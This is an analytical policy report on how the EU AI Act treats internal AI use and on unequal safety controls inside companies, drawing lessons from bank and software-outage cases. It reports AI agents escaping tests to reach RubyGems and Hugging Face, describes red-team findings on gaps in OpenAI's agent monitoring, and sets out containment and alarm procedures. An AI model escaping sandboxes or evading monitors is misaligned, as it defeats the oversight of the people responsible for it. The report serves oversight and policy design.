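If a company releases a model, the duties also cover the period before release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the duties apply from the start of the model's large pre-training run until its retirement. It is harder to determine whether they apply to a model that never leaves the company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines the main provisions, and the table draws largely on that analysis.

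| Provision | For covering internal deployment | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a): putting a system into service | The definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union" | It applies to systems and does not mention models |
| Article 2(1)(a): placing a system or model on the market | Supply can be free of charge, and Commission guidelines give use in internal processes as an example | This stretches the ordinary meaning and leaves little difference from putting into service |
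| Article 2(1)(b): deployers in the EU | A company whose EU staff use its own system can be a deployer | It does not reach use elsewhere |
| Article 2(1)(c): output used in the EU | It can cover research that a system does abroad and EU staff then use | It does not reach output that stays abroad |
| Article 3(63): definition of a general-purpose model | The exclusion for research ends once the model is on the market | It leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before then |
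| Recital 97: models inside systems | A model counts as on the market once its developer puts a system containing it into service | Model duties do not apply to some purely internal processes |
| Article 2(6): scientific research | Only systems or models made and used solely for scientific research are exempt | The Act does not define scientific research |
| Article 2(8): earlier research and testing | The exemption ends when the company puts the system into service internally | It covers research, testing and development before that point |

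Much depends on Recital 97, under which the model inside an internal coding agent would arguably count as being on the market, because the agent is a system that the company puts into service for its own use. The weakness of this argument is that recitals, which are explanatory passages, can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and the exclusion for research models is in an article.

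The recital also exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes code for a customer product would have trouble meeting those conditions, but one that only runs experiments might meet them, even if the experiments carried more risk.

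Pistillo also argues that excluding general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones. Overall, Pistillo thinks the Act could cover most internal deployment but considers the question open. Kwon and Casper reach a similar conclusion, but they cite an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so they provide little independent support. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

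Even if the EU AI Act covers internal models, regulators may not get much detail about them. Kwon and Casper think the AI Office would mainly see a company's general safety framework and its reports of serious incidents, because the Code requires detailed reports only for models placed on the market. But if Recital 97 treats an internal model as placed on the market, the company should arguably have to submit a detailed report for it too.

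### The research exemption and the Commission's questions

Pistillo uses EU chemicals law to explain what might count as scientific research. The law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve its production, and it can take place at full scale. By analogy, training a model with a hidden flaw to see whether researchers can detect it would be scientific research, but using agents to improve the next commercial model would not.

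This analogy helps but doesn't settle the question. AI research has no obvious equivalent of a tonne, and in EU data protection law, scientific research has a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. But the AI Act's recitals distinguish product-oriented research from scientific research, which supports Pistillo's narrower reading.

The exemption for testing before release is more relevant to the security breaches that began in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think it exempts those tests from the Act. This argument would fail for any model that was already on the market when it was tested. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but the Commission may not be able to rely on that exclusion because both companies had intended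 to keep the tests away from real targets.

The Commission could instead treat the breaches as evidence that a company had assessed its risks badly. Both companies have other models on the EU market, so they cannot easily claim to be outside the Act altogether. The Commission might still have to show that a mistake in a research test was also a failure to manage the risks of a model the Act covers.

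The European Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July 2026, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August, and detailed rules for model evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August. By the end of August, the office had sent information requests to more than 30 developers, according to Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

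In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

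Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026). Bloomberg's sources thought the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

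The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would achieve little if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and was using another. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company fixes a safety problem. Cutting off access would suit a test environment much better than a recall would.

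The Commission's power to demand information may be more useful for internal models. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers can itself lead to a fine. The Commission could therefore learn more about a company's tests even while the scope of the exemption remained in dispute. It would also need staff to assess the answers, and according to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

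In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that the Act required, which suggests the Commission thinks the reporting duty can apply to tests. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the later Hugging Face breach was also reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

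### Do lighter duties attract risky use?

Kwon and Casper argue that companies will organise their activities to keep the competitive advantages of internal AI. If regulators concentrate on releases, the most capable systems may stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest. This is a reasonable inference from companies' incentives, but Kwon and Casper do not identify a company that moved a risky use, or kept a model internal, because the law was more lenient there.

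Companies have stronger models internally than they have released. Pistillo cites METR's finding that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average in early 2026. But this gap would exist without any legal incentive, because developers need time to finish and test a model. Anthropic also said it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws could have helped attackers.

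The timing of earlier cases also suggests causes other than the law. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before releasing it in March 2023, long before any of these laws applied. Anthropic's contractor gap began in May 2025, before the EU duties took effect and California passed SB 53. It came from a copied setting, and nobody appears to have chosen it to reduce legal duties. Companies also have a technical reason to switch off safeguards in capability tests, whatever the law requires.

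There is weak evidence that lighter legal duties on internal use have not had a large effect on how long companies keep models internal. A large effect might have lengthened these periods after the laws took effect, but Delaney and colleagues think they have become shorter. The period was six weeks for Mythos Preview, compared with six months for GPT-4. This evidence covers very few models, and competition to release products could easily hide a smaller legal influence.

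A transparency report costs very little compared with what a successful model can earn, so a company has little reason to withhold a product just to avoid the report. The law is more likely to affect decisions that cost almost nothing. For example, a company could call a project research instead of deployment, count its internal users narrowly, or keep a system and its output away from EU staff. Each choice might seem reasonable to the lawyer or manager who made it.

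OpenAI's missing report on the RubyGems incident is the closest thing to direct evidence. The company may have believed that the Act did not cover tests, but it may also have overlooked its duty to report or judged the incident less serious than the Commission did. Even if it believed the Act did not cover tests, that would show only that unclear law affected what it reported, not that it affected the decision to run the tests internally, which OpenAI had its own reasons for.

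Stronger evidence would have to come from inside companies, such as legal advice recommending that a team classify its work as research, or records of projects that changed category after a law took effect. A clear decision from the Commission on the research exemption would allow a better test, because companies' legal duties would change while their technical reasons for testing stayed the same. If the law required the same paperwork for every safety experiment as for a product launch, researchers might run fewer experiments, and Kwon and Casper accept that overly broad rules could discourage useful ones.

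## Unequal controls inside banks and software companies

AI companies keep most records of their internal decisions private, so some of the clearest accounts of unequal controls come from other industries. US Senate investigators obtained internal emails and risk reports from a bank that lost billions of dollars, and two software companies published detailed explanations of outages they had caused. A study of American bank supervision measured how much two reviewers can differ when they apply the same rules to the same bank.

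### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

JPMorgan Chase takes in more money from depositors than it lends. In 2012 its Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of the surplus, mostly in safe bonds. The CIO also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. JPMorgan's investment bank routinely traded similar contracts.

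*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reports that the portfolio tripled in three months, from $51 billion in net face value at the end of 2011 to $157 billion. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

Traders in JPMorgan's investment bank worked under detailed limits, but the limits on its Chief Investment Office (CIO) applied only to the office as a whole, and none specifically addressed the size or concentration of the synthetic portfolio, according to a task force JPMorgan set up to investigate the losses. The task force thought the bank had failed to strengthen its oversight of the CIO as the office's trading grew larger and more complex. The lighter controls had made more sense when the CIO mainly held safe bonds. The CIO also had no outside clients, and the bank described the portfolio as a hedge against losses elsewhere.

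Even the CIO's own risk limits and advisory levels gave plenty of warning. The office exceeded them more than 330 times between January and April 2012, or about four times per trading day. One limit was on *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January the CIO's trading pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for several days. Senior managers raised the limit temporarily, and the bank then approved a new VaR model that the CIO had been developing. The CIO's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were no safer.

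Part of the model ran on spreadsheets, and the task force found an error in one of them. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so every calculated change was half the correct size. JPMorgan abandoned the model in May and revised the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

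Early in 2012, another risk measure had projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a CIO risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The projection was close to the actual loss partly by luck, because the measure estimated losses in an extremely bad year, not a likely one. Someone should still have asked why a hedge could lose so much.

The two businesses also priced their contracts differently. Dealers quote one price for buying and a higher one for selling, and the investment bank generally used the midpoint. From late January, the CIO's traders chose more favourable prices within that range, which made their losses look smaller. Other banks disputed the CIO's valuations by as much as $690 million. In May, JPMorgan's deputy chief risk officer told the CIO to price its contracts as the investment bank did, and JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter revenue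 by $660 million. JPMorgan could have found the difference months earlier by comparing the prices its two businesses gave the same contracts.

JPMorgan replaced the CIO's leadership, introduced more detailed limits and moved most of the remaining portfolio to the investment bank. It also paid about $1 billion in penalties to American and British regulators. More detailed limits alone would probably not have prevented the losses, because managers had responded to the existing ones by raising them, changing the model or letting the breaches continue. The head of the CIO ordered the traders to stop on 23 March, but most of the losses came afterwards because the positions were too large to sell quickly.

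### CrowdStrike's content updates

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. Its main program, called a sensor, runs deep inside the operating system and watches for signs of attack. CrowdStrike tested each new version of the sensor extensively and released it in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The company also sent out *Rapid Response Content*, small files that specify which behaviour the sensor should look for. After an automated check, these files went to all customers' machines at once, including those of customers who had chosen an older sensor. Attackers change their methods constantly, so protection that takes weeks to arrive may come too late. The files also contained settings for the sensor to interpret rather than new program code, which presumably made them seem less dangerous.

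On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) describes the file as released "as part of regular operations". Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

The fault had been there since February. Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* explains that a new type of content called for 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. Early files of this type accepted any value for the last piece, so the sensor did not have to read it. The July file required a particular value. When the sensor tried to read the missing piece, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

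According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, nobody tested the July file on a real machine before releasing it because the company relied on its March tests of the new content type, the automated checker and the success of earlier files. The checker had its own fault and passed the file. The earlier files had worked only because none of them used the last piece, so their success was no evidence that a file using it would work.

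CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this could not repair machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many by hand. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This was close to normal, since the number of connected sensors usually varies by about 1% from week to week.

If CrowdStrike had released the file in stages, starting with 1% of the affected machines and waiting an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for content and given customers more control over when they receive it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) also lists a new check that stops the sensor from reading past the available information. That check fixes this particular fault,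 while staged releases limit the damage even from faults nobody has found yet. CrowdStrike also hired two outside security firms to review the sensor's code and the company's release process.

### Cloudflare's configuration changes

Sixteen months later, a similar difference in how software and settings were released caused two outages at Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects the traffic of many websites. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes both release processes. New software goes first to employees' traffic, then to growing shares of customers, starting with users of the free service. The system can automatically restore the old version if something goes wrong. But a change to settings reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds.

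Cloudflare wanted this speed for much the same reason as CrowdStrike. It constantly updates a file that helps its software tell human visitors from automated programs (bots), because the people who run harmful bots keep changing their tactics. Customers also expect their own changes, such as a new security rule, to take effect immediately.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers were gradually changing the permissions on a database that produced the bot file. The change made the database list many entries twice, which pushed the file past the 200 entries that the traffic software could accept. The software failed when it read the file, causing Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

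The company released the database change gradually, but every few minutes the database produced a new file that went to the entire network at once, so a change to one part of the database could affect every server. The gradual release also made the fault harder to diagnose. The file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered. Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to fail at the same time.

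The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a widely used web programming tool. Engineers began gradually releasing a change that let their security filter examine larger requests, then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off through the instant configuration system. This triggered an error in an older version of the traffic software. Cloudflare (2025) reported that requests making up about 28% of its web traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

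The engineers had followed the standard procedure for the company's *kill switch*, which quickly disables a faulty rule, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before, and the error had gone unnoticed in the code for years. After the November outage, Prince had listed "more global kill switches" among the planned improvements. A kill switch is useful in an emergency, but using one also changes a live system, and this change went through the route with the fewest checks.

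Cloudflare already knew about the problem with that route and had been working since November on gradual releases for configuration changes. It thinks these would have helped limit the second outage, but it had not finished them by then.

### Cloudflare's repairs in 2026

On 19 December 2025, Cloudflare announced a plan that took priority over all its other work. The company promised to release configuration changes in the same stages as software, and aimed to do this on all its production systems by the end of March 2026. It also promised to make its systems cope better with faulty inputs and to improve emergency access.

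One of the repairs caused another outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff removed these blocks by hand when customers asked. Engineers wrote an automated task to replace this risky work. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but its request left out a value and returned every block. The task then began deleting them all.

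The task withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. Its gradual pace limited the damage, although the planned health checks were not yet running there. Restoring everything took much longer, and the incident lasted more than six hours.

Cloudflare's staff had reviewed the code and successfully tested the steps a customer would take to remove a block, but they had not tested what would happen when an automated task changed customers' data without a specific request. A review of an AI model can have the same weakness if testers examine what it does for a person in a chat but not as an unattended agent.

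The table compares the four changes.

| Change | How it spread | What happened | Time until engineers fixed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized bot file, November | To the whole network, with a new file every few minutes | Most core traffic failed, at first on and off | About 3 hours |
| Larger requests for the security filter, December | In stages | Engineers noticed a problem with a testing tool; no outage | Not applicable |
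| Testing tool switched off, December | To the whole network within seconds | About 28% of web traffic failed | About 25 minutes |
| Automated removal of address blocks, February | Gradually | About a quarter of customers' own address blocks withdrawn | 50 minutes to stop, several more hours to repair |

Gradual release gave engineers time to notice mistakes but did not prevent them. Four changes are too few to compare the two methods statistically, and they also differed in many other ways.

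Cloudflare declared the plan complete on 1 May 2026, about a month after its target (*Code Orange*, 2026). Its main new tool, Snapstone, packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with automatic checks and reversal. Teams could already do this, but it took considerable effort, so they did it inconsistently. This resembles the weakest-link problem described earlier. Snapstone reduces the effort each team needs, so Cloudflare doesn't have to rely only on persuasion.

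Cloudflare also wrote mandatory engineering rules, and AI reviewers check all its code against them. A person then reviews any possible violation. The company says these rules would have stopped the faulty code behind the November and December outages. This is plausible, but the rules came partly from studying those outages, so the claim doesn't show how many unfamiliar faults they would catch.

In its December plan, Cloudflare promised gradual release for "any" configuration change. By May, internal changes had "in most cases" stopped spreading instantly. The exceptions may be justified, since an urgent defence against an attack can be much less useful if it arrives hours late. But Cloudflare has not said how many changes still spread instantly, and a similar outage would be most likely to start with one of them.

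Strict security controls also slowed Cloudflare's repairs during both 2025 outages. They kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed, and only a handful of people could use the emergency routes around them. The company has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. This should shorten outages, but it also gives more people a way around the normal checks, so Cloudflare has more reason to monitor who uses it.

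### Two supervisors for the same bank

These cases show the harm a loosely checked route can allow, but not how much of the difference came from the reviewers. JPMorgan's two businesses, for example, did different work. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, addresses this problem by studying what happened when different supervisors examined the same bank.

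American banks can get their charter, or licence, from a state or the federal government. A state agency and a federal agency jointly supervise state-chartered banks and take turns examining many of them. Both rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for the weakest, which covers matters such as capital, management and loan quality.

The fixed rotation avoids two problems that would make a simple comparison of banks under different supervisors misleading, because neither the bank nor the supervisor decides whose turn it is. Banks choose their charter, so a weak bank might seek out a lenient supervisor. A supervisor might also concentrate on banks already in trouble, and its low ratings would reflect the banks it had picked.

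The comparison can be written in simplified form as

rating = *bank* + *period* + *d* × *federal* + *other influences*

Here *bank* stands for the lasting features of each bank, *period* stands for conditions that affect all banks at that time, and *federal* is 1 when a federal supervisor leads the examination and 0 when a state supervisor does. The average difference in strictness is *d*. Suppose the state and the federal agency take turns examining a bank, starting with the state, and their ratings are 2, 3, 2 and 3. That bank might really have worsened and recovered in time with the rotation, but thousands of banks would be very unlikely to do so, especially when their rotations are at different points.

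Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed this by raising ratings more often when their turn came. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported worse loans, held more capital relative to their risks, and earned lower returns on their assets. Stricter supervision therefore made the banks less profitable but probably safer.

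More banks failed, and fewer repaid their government assistance, where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on ratings because the rotation does not randomise states or their economies. A state with a deep recession might have had both lenient supervisors and many failures. Still, we would expect this pattern if leniency let problems grow.

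The study attributes the leniency to state supervisors giving more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, having fewer resources. It found no support for the suspicion that they were protecting their chances of a job at the banks. A ban on taking such jobs would therefore do little about a supervisor who worries that strictness will reduce local lending. Both supervisors already had the same written standard, and that was not enough to make their decisions consistent.

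### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

In each case, controls were looser because of how people described the activity. JPMorgan called its portfolio a hedge, CrowdStrike treated its files as content, and Cloudflare's engineers switched off what they regarded as an internal testing tool. Each description was roughly accurate at some point, but it described the activity's purpose and gave little indication of the damage it could do. "Internal use" and "research" likewise describe what an AI model is for and give little indication of its risk.

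Cloudflare had a good reason to send out bot defences quickly, just as AI companies have a good reason to let researchers try new models quickly. In both cases, somebody has to separate the few uses that need the fast route from the many that go through it only because it is available. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needed near-instant changes.

Warnings can be as ineffective in an AI company as they were at JPMorgan. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. Better detection would not have been enough in either company without a rule requiring staff to stop after a warning.

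The biggest difference is how soon a failure becomes visible. Cloudflare's automated alerts led it to declare an incident three minutes after the December change. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biological classifiers for almost a year, because a dangerous answer looks like any other completed conversation unless somebody checks it. JPMorgan is a closer match to Anthropic than the software companies are, since its traders could make losses look smaller for several months. But the traders could not hide the losses indefinitely from the banks on the other side of the contracts, which had their own money at stake, whereas a person who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to complain.

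Gradual release is therefore much less useful against misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse and a company detects a tenth of such cases, a first stage of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of revealing a problem. At CrowdStrike, a first stage of a few hundred machines would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because the affected computers crashed.

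Cloudflare releases new software to its own staff first so that a fault will disrupt only their work. AI companies often give staff a new model first too, but this can put the most powerful model on some of the least-checked routes.

A faulty software file causes the same damage whether or not another route is better protected. But a person whose request is blocked on one route may try another, and an AI agent may look for another way to finish its task. An AI company therefore cannot judge a route only by the harm it has caused so far.

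AI companies also have a harder time than Cloudflare did in copying the strict route's checks to other routes. Cloudflare could release configuration changes in the same stages as software because both still worked when they arrived more slowly. A blocking classifier would defeat the purpose of many capability tests, so an AI company sometimes needs a compensating control instead.

Finally, JPMorgan's shareholders bore most of its trading losses, and Cloudflare's customers knew which company had failed them. The victims of a misused AI model may be strangers to the company that provided it and never learn that a model was involved, so the company may have much less reason to fix the route that allowed the misuse.

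## Deciding when standards may differ, and closing the gaps

Some of a company's work would become impossible if it removed the differences between its routes by applying its strictest rules to all of them. For example, a test of dangerous capabilities mostly measures the classifier if a blocking classifier is switched on. Vetted, identifiable employees also pose different risks from anonymous customers, so a given check may be less useful in a staff tool than in a public app.

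The same safeguards are not always available either. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model still in development may not have finished its safety training, so its refusals may be unreliable. OpenAI therefore varies its main protection by stage. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it contains models in sandboxes during research, tests and closely monitors them when staff use them, and adds safeguards against large-scale misuse when customers use them.

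### What uniform strictness costs

Strict checks produce false alarms that someone has to review. Suppose one staff session in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches every harmful session but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would read about 100 false alarms for each real one. If the company instead monitored only the tenth of sessions in which an agent can reach sensitive systems, and 80% of the harmful sessions were among them, that number would fall to about a dozen. The monitor would miss a fifth of the harmful sessions, but reviewers might still catch more overall, because people who see a hundred false alarms in a row tend to stop looking closely.

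Strictness can also drive honest people away, as Hugging Face found while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse the large volume of attack records with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, ran it on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

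The strict filter had sent a legitimate user to a route that no AI company was checking. Hugging Face saw an advantage in this, since the attackers' data and the credentials in it never left its own systems, and it might have preferred that arrangement even without the filter. Providers still have reason to refuse attack code from strangers, because an attacker can claim to be an investigator. An exemption for vetted users would have helped, but a company in the middle of a break-in has little time to apply for one, so providers could approve security teams in advance.

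The share of requests a company can tolerate losing to an unchecked route depends on how much the stricter filter improves on the old one. In the earlier example of a nearly perfect public filter, losing just under 1% of requests cancelled the gain. A staff tool has more room to improve. If a stricter filter raised its chance of stopping a risky request from 80% to 99%, the company would stop more risky requests overall unless more than about 19% of them moved to the unchecked route.

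### A test for looser routes

None of this excuses a route that is loose only because nobody tightened it. A looser standard is justified if a compensating control meets four conditions:

1. It covers the same risk as the missing safeguard.
2. A named person is responsible for it.
3. Somebody regularly checks that it works.
4. It expires on a set date, or when a new model arrives, unless somebody renews it.

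The hardest of these conditions to meet is that a replacement safeguard must cover the same risk. A sandbox limits what an agent can do to other computers, so in a hacking test it can replace a filter against cyberattacks. It doesn't protect against a dangerous biological answer, which anyone who reads it can remember and use, so a test of biological knowledge needs limits on who can read the transcripts. Similarly, background checks reduce the danger from malicious employees but not from an agent that works unattended.

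One person should be responsible, because two organisations can each assume that the other has checked something, as may have happened with the open connection in Anthropic's tests. A permission's expiry should depend on the model as well as the date. The UK AI Security Institute had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access, but the same access became more dangerous with stronger models.

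The table applies the conditions to three typical routes.

| | Capability test | Staff coding agent | Contractor platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard that the company loosens | Blocking classifier | Human approval of each command | Blocking classifier |
| Does another control cover the same risk? | Yes, with isolation for hacking tests and restricted transcripts for biology | Mostly, with narrow permissions and live monitoring | No, if vendors check only skills and reliability |
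| Who is responsible? | The head of the test | The head of the team that runs the tool | Often unclear between company and vendor |
| How can somebody check the control? | Try to reach the internet before each test | Plant suspicious actions and see whether the monitor reacts | Send a request that the classifier should block |
| When should the exception end? | With the test, or with a new model | With a new model or wider permissions | With the contractor's assignment |
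| Result | Justified | Justified where monitoring reaches | Unjustified for most contractors |

For hacking tests, Anthropic's August 2026 requirements for outside evaluators come close to meeting the conditions. Anthropic wants evaluators to use a sandbox with no internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. The model should first try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a solution.

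Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions. A model that reads "You do not have internet access" may mistake a real website for part of the exercise, as Anthropic's models apparently did. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the sandbox fails. But the published requirements set no expiry date for exceptions, so an evaluator could apply an old exception to a more capable model.

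How much of the staff coding agent's activity is monitored depends on which tool the employee uses. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week study in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research estimated how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity its monitoring covered before 21 July. According to METR's figures, reported in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), the monitoring system could examine 99.2% of the internal traffic from Codex. METR estimated that it could examine only about 75% to 94% of other agent traffic sent through an internal interface from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. An engineer who used Codex therefore had a compensating control that a colleague using the same model through the other interface may have lacked.

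OpenAI put the coding traffic that escaped its monitoring at under 0.1%, while METR's figure implies 0.8%. The figures may cover different dates or use different definitions, but the discrepancy is a reason to let outsiders do some of the counting. The researchers also found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

On a contractor platform, most people rate ordinary answers and never need a dangerous one, so the classifier can stay on. Red-teamers may need an exception if their job is to find faults in the model's own training, because a classifier that blocks the answer hides the fault. A company could give them a separate route, with proper vetting, an assigned subject and access that ends with the job. Someone could then compare each transcript with the assignment. Anthropic's setting instead removed the classifiers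 for everyone on its platforms.

### Procedures for finding and closing gaps

A company can't apply this test to a route it has forgotten, so it needs a list of all its routes. If managers write the list from memory, they could easily leave out contractors, as Anthropic's February risk report did. It is safer to build the list from the requests that reach the computers running the models. Each request carries a credential, so the company can group requests by credential and find out who is responsible for each group. Such a list would soon include any platforms as busy as Anthropic's contractor platforms.

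The inventory should record who can use each route, which models it reaches and which checks run on it. The record of checks may be wrong. A list compiled in 2025 might have included Anthropic's contractor platforms but wrongly recorded that their classifiers were on. It would also miss someone who used a stolen key on a correctly listed route. Counting is also difficult. Researchers from METR and Redwood had access to OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff, but METR's estimate still had a range of 19 percentage points.

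A minimum standard for all routes should include only measures that no legitimate use needs to switch off. Every route, including a capability test, can have a known user, a responsible manager, a way to stop the activity, and records that neither the user nor the model can edit. A blocking classifier should not be part of the minimum, because some legitimate uses need it switched off. OpenAI's planned common monitoring baseline is such a minimum for its research systems. It covers accounts, permissions and networks, so it could reveal an agent taking over an internal service, but it would not distinguish a person asking for help with a pathogen from any other user. Teams may also treat the minimum as all they have to do, a risk that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in their own disclosure proposals.

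Safeguards should be on by default for every new route. A team that needs to remove one has to ask for approval, which the company can limit to that route. Someone who copied the team's settings would not get the permission, so the classifier would stay on. This would probably have prevented the contractor gap, but it would not help with an approval that was wrong from the start.

The approvals belong in a register of exceptions, which lists the missing safeguard, the reason, the compensating control, the person responsible, the number of users and the expiry date. A rise in users far above the approved figure can trigger a new review. Expiry dates keep the number of open exceptions manageable only if managers refuse some renewals. If teams open ten exceptions a month, each lasting three months, and managers renew a third of those that expire, about 45 will be open at any time. If managers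 renew nine in ten, the number will climb towards 300, and the company will have the same problem with old waivers that NASA had. The register also covers only known gaps.

Alarms can find some of the other gaps. The company can regularly send each route a harmless message that the classifier is set to treat as dangerous, with an alarm that goes off if the message is neither blocked nor recorded. Anthropic's contractor platforms would have failed this test on the first day. The company can also compare the number of answers a model gives with the number in the logs. The alarm has to run separately from the system it checks, or one setting could switch off both. These checks show only that the classifier and the logs are working, so somebody who words a dangerous request cleverly could still get an answer.

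Finally, somebody must have the authority to halt work when an alarm goes off. An engineer on call at night may hesitate to stop an expensive test that senior colleagues want, so the company should say in advance that stopping is the expected choice when the evidence is unclear. It should also decide who can approve a restart. Halting work limits damage only from problems that set off an alarm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

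Both companies adopted versions of these procedures after the summer's incidents. The table separates what was working by late August from what was still being built.

| Company | Change | Status in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pause an activity if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | In force |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions in training, tests and staff coding | Running for frontier models; still expanding to other work with tools |
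| OpenAI | Common monitoring baseline for research systems | Under construction |
| OpenAI | A tool for halting tests across the company, and automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert | Under construction |
| OpenAI | Written rules on who can pause, isolate and restart work | In preparation |
| Anthropic | Live classifier that blocks escape attempts in tests | Running |
| Anthropic | A similar classifier for higher-risk training | Running in most cases; some training environments still on hold |
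| Anthropic | Offline monitoring of other internal agent use | Extended to most of it |
| Anthropic | Controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections | Under construction |
| Anthropic | Requirements for outside evaluators | In use |

In its technical report, OpenAI lists the monitoring baseline and the halting tool under the heading "Changes made", but writes that it "is establishing" the baseline and "is developing" the tool. By late October, OpenAI had strengthened its containment and was resuming frontier training. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system in operation, with several automated layers, human responders and audits of internal traffic.

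The 30-minute rule applies to the most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI aims to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a problem. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The whole process should therefore take about an hour, but in July OpenAI's staff took more than five times as long.

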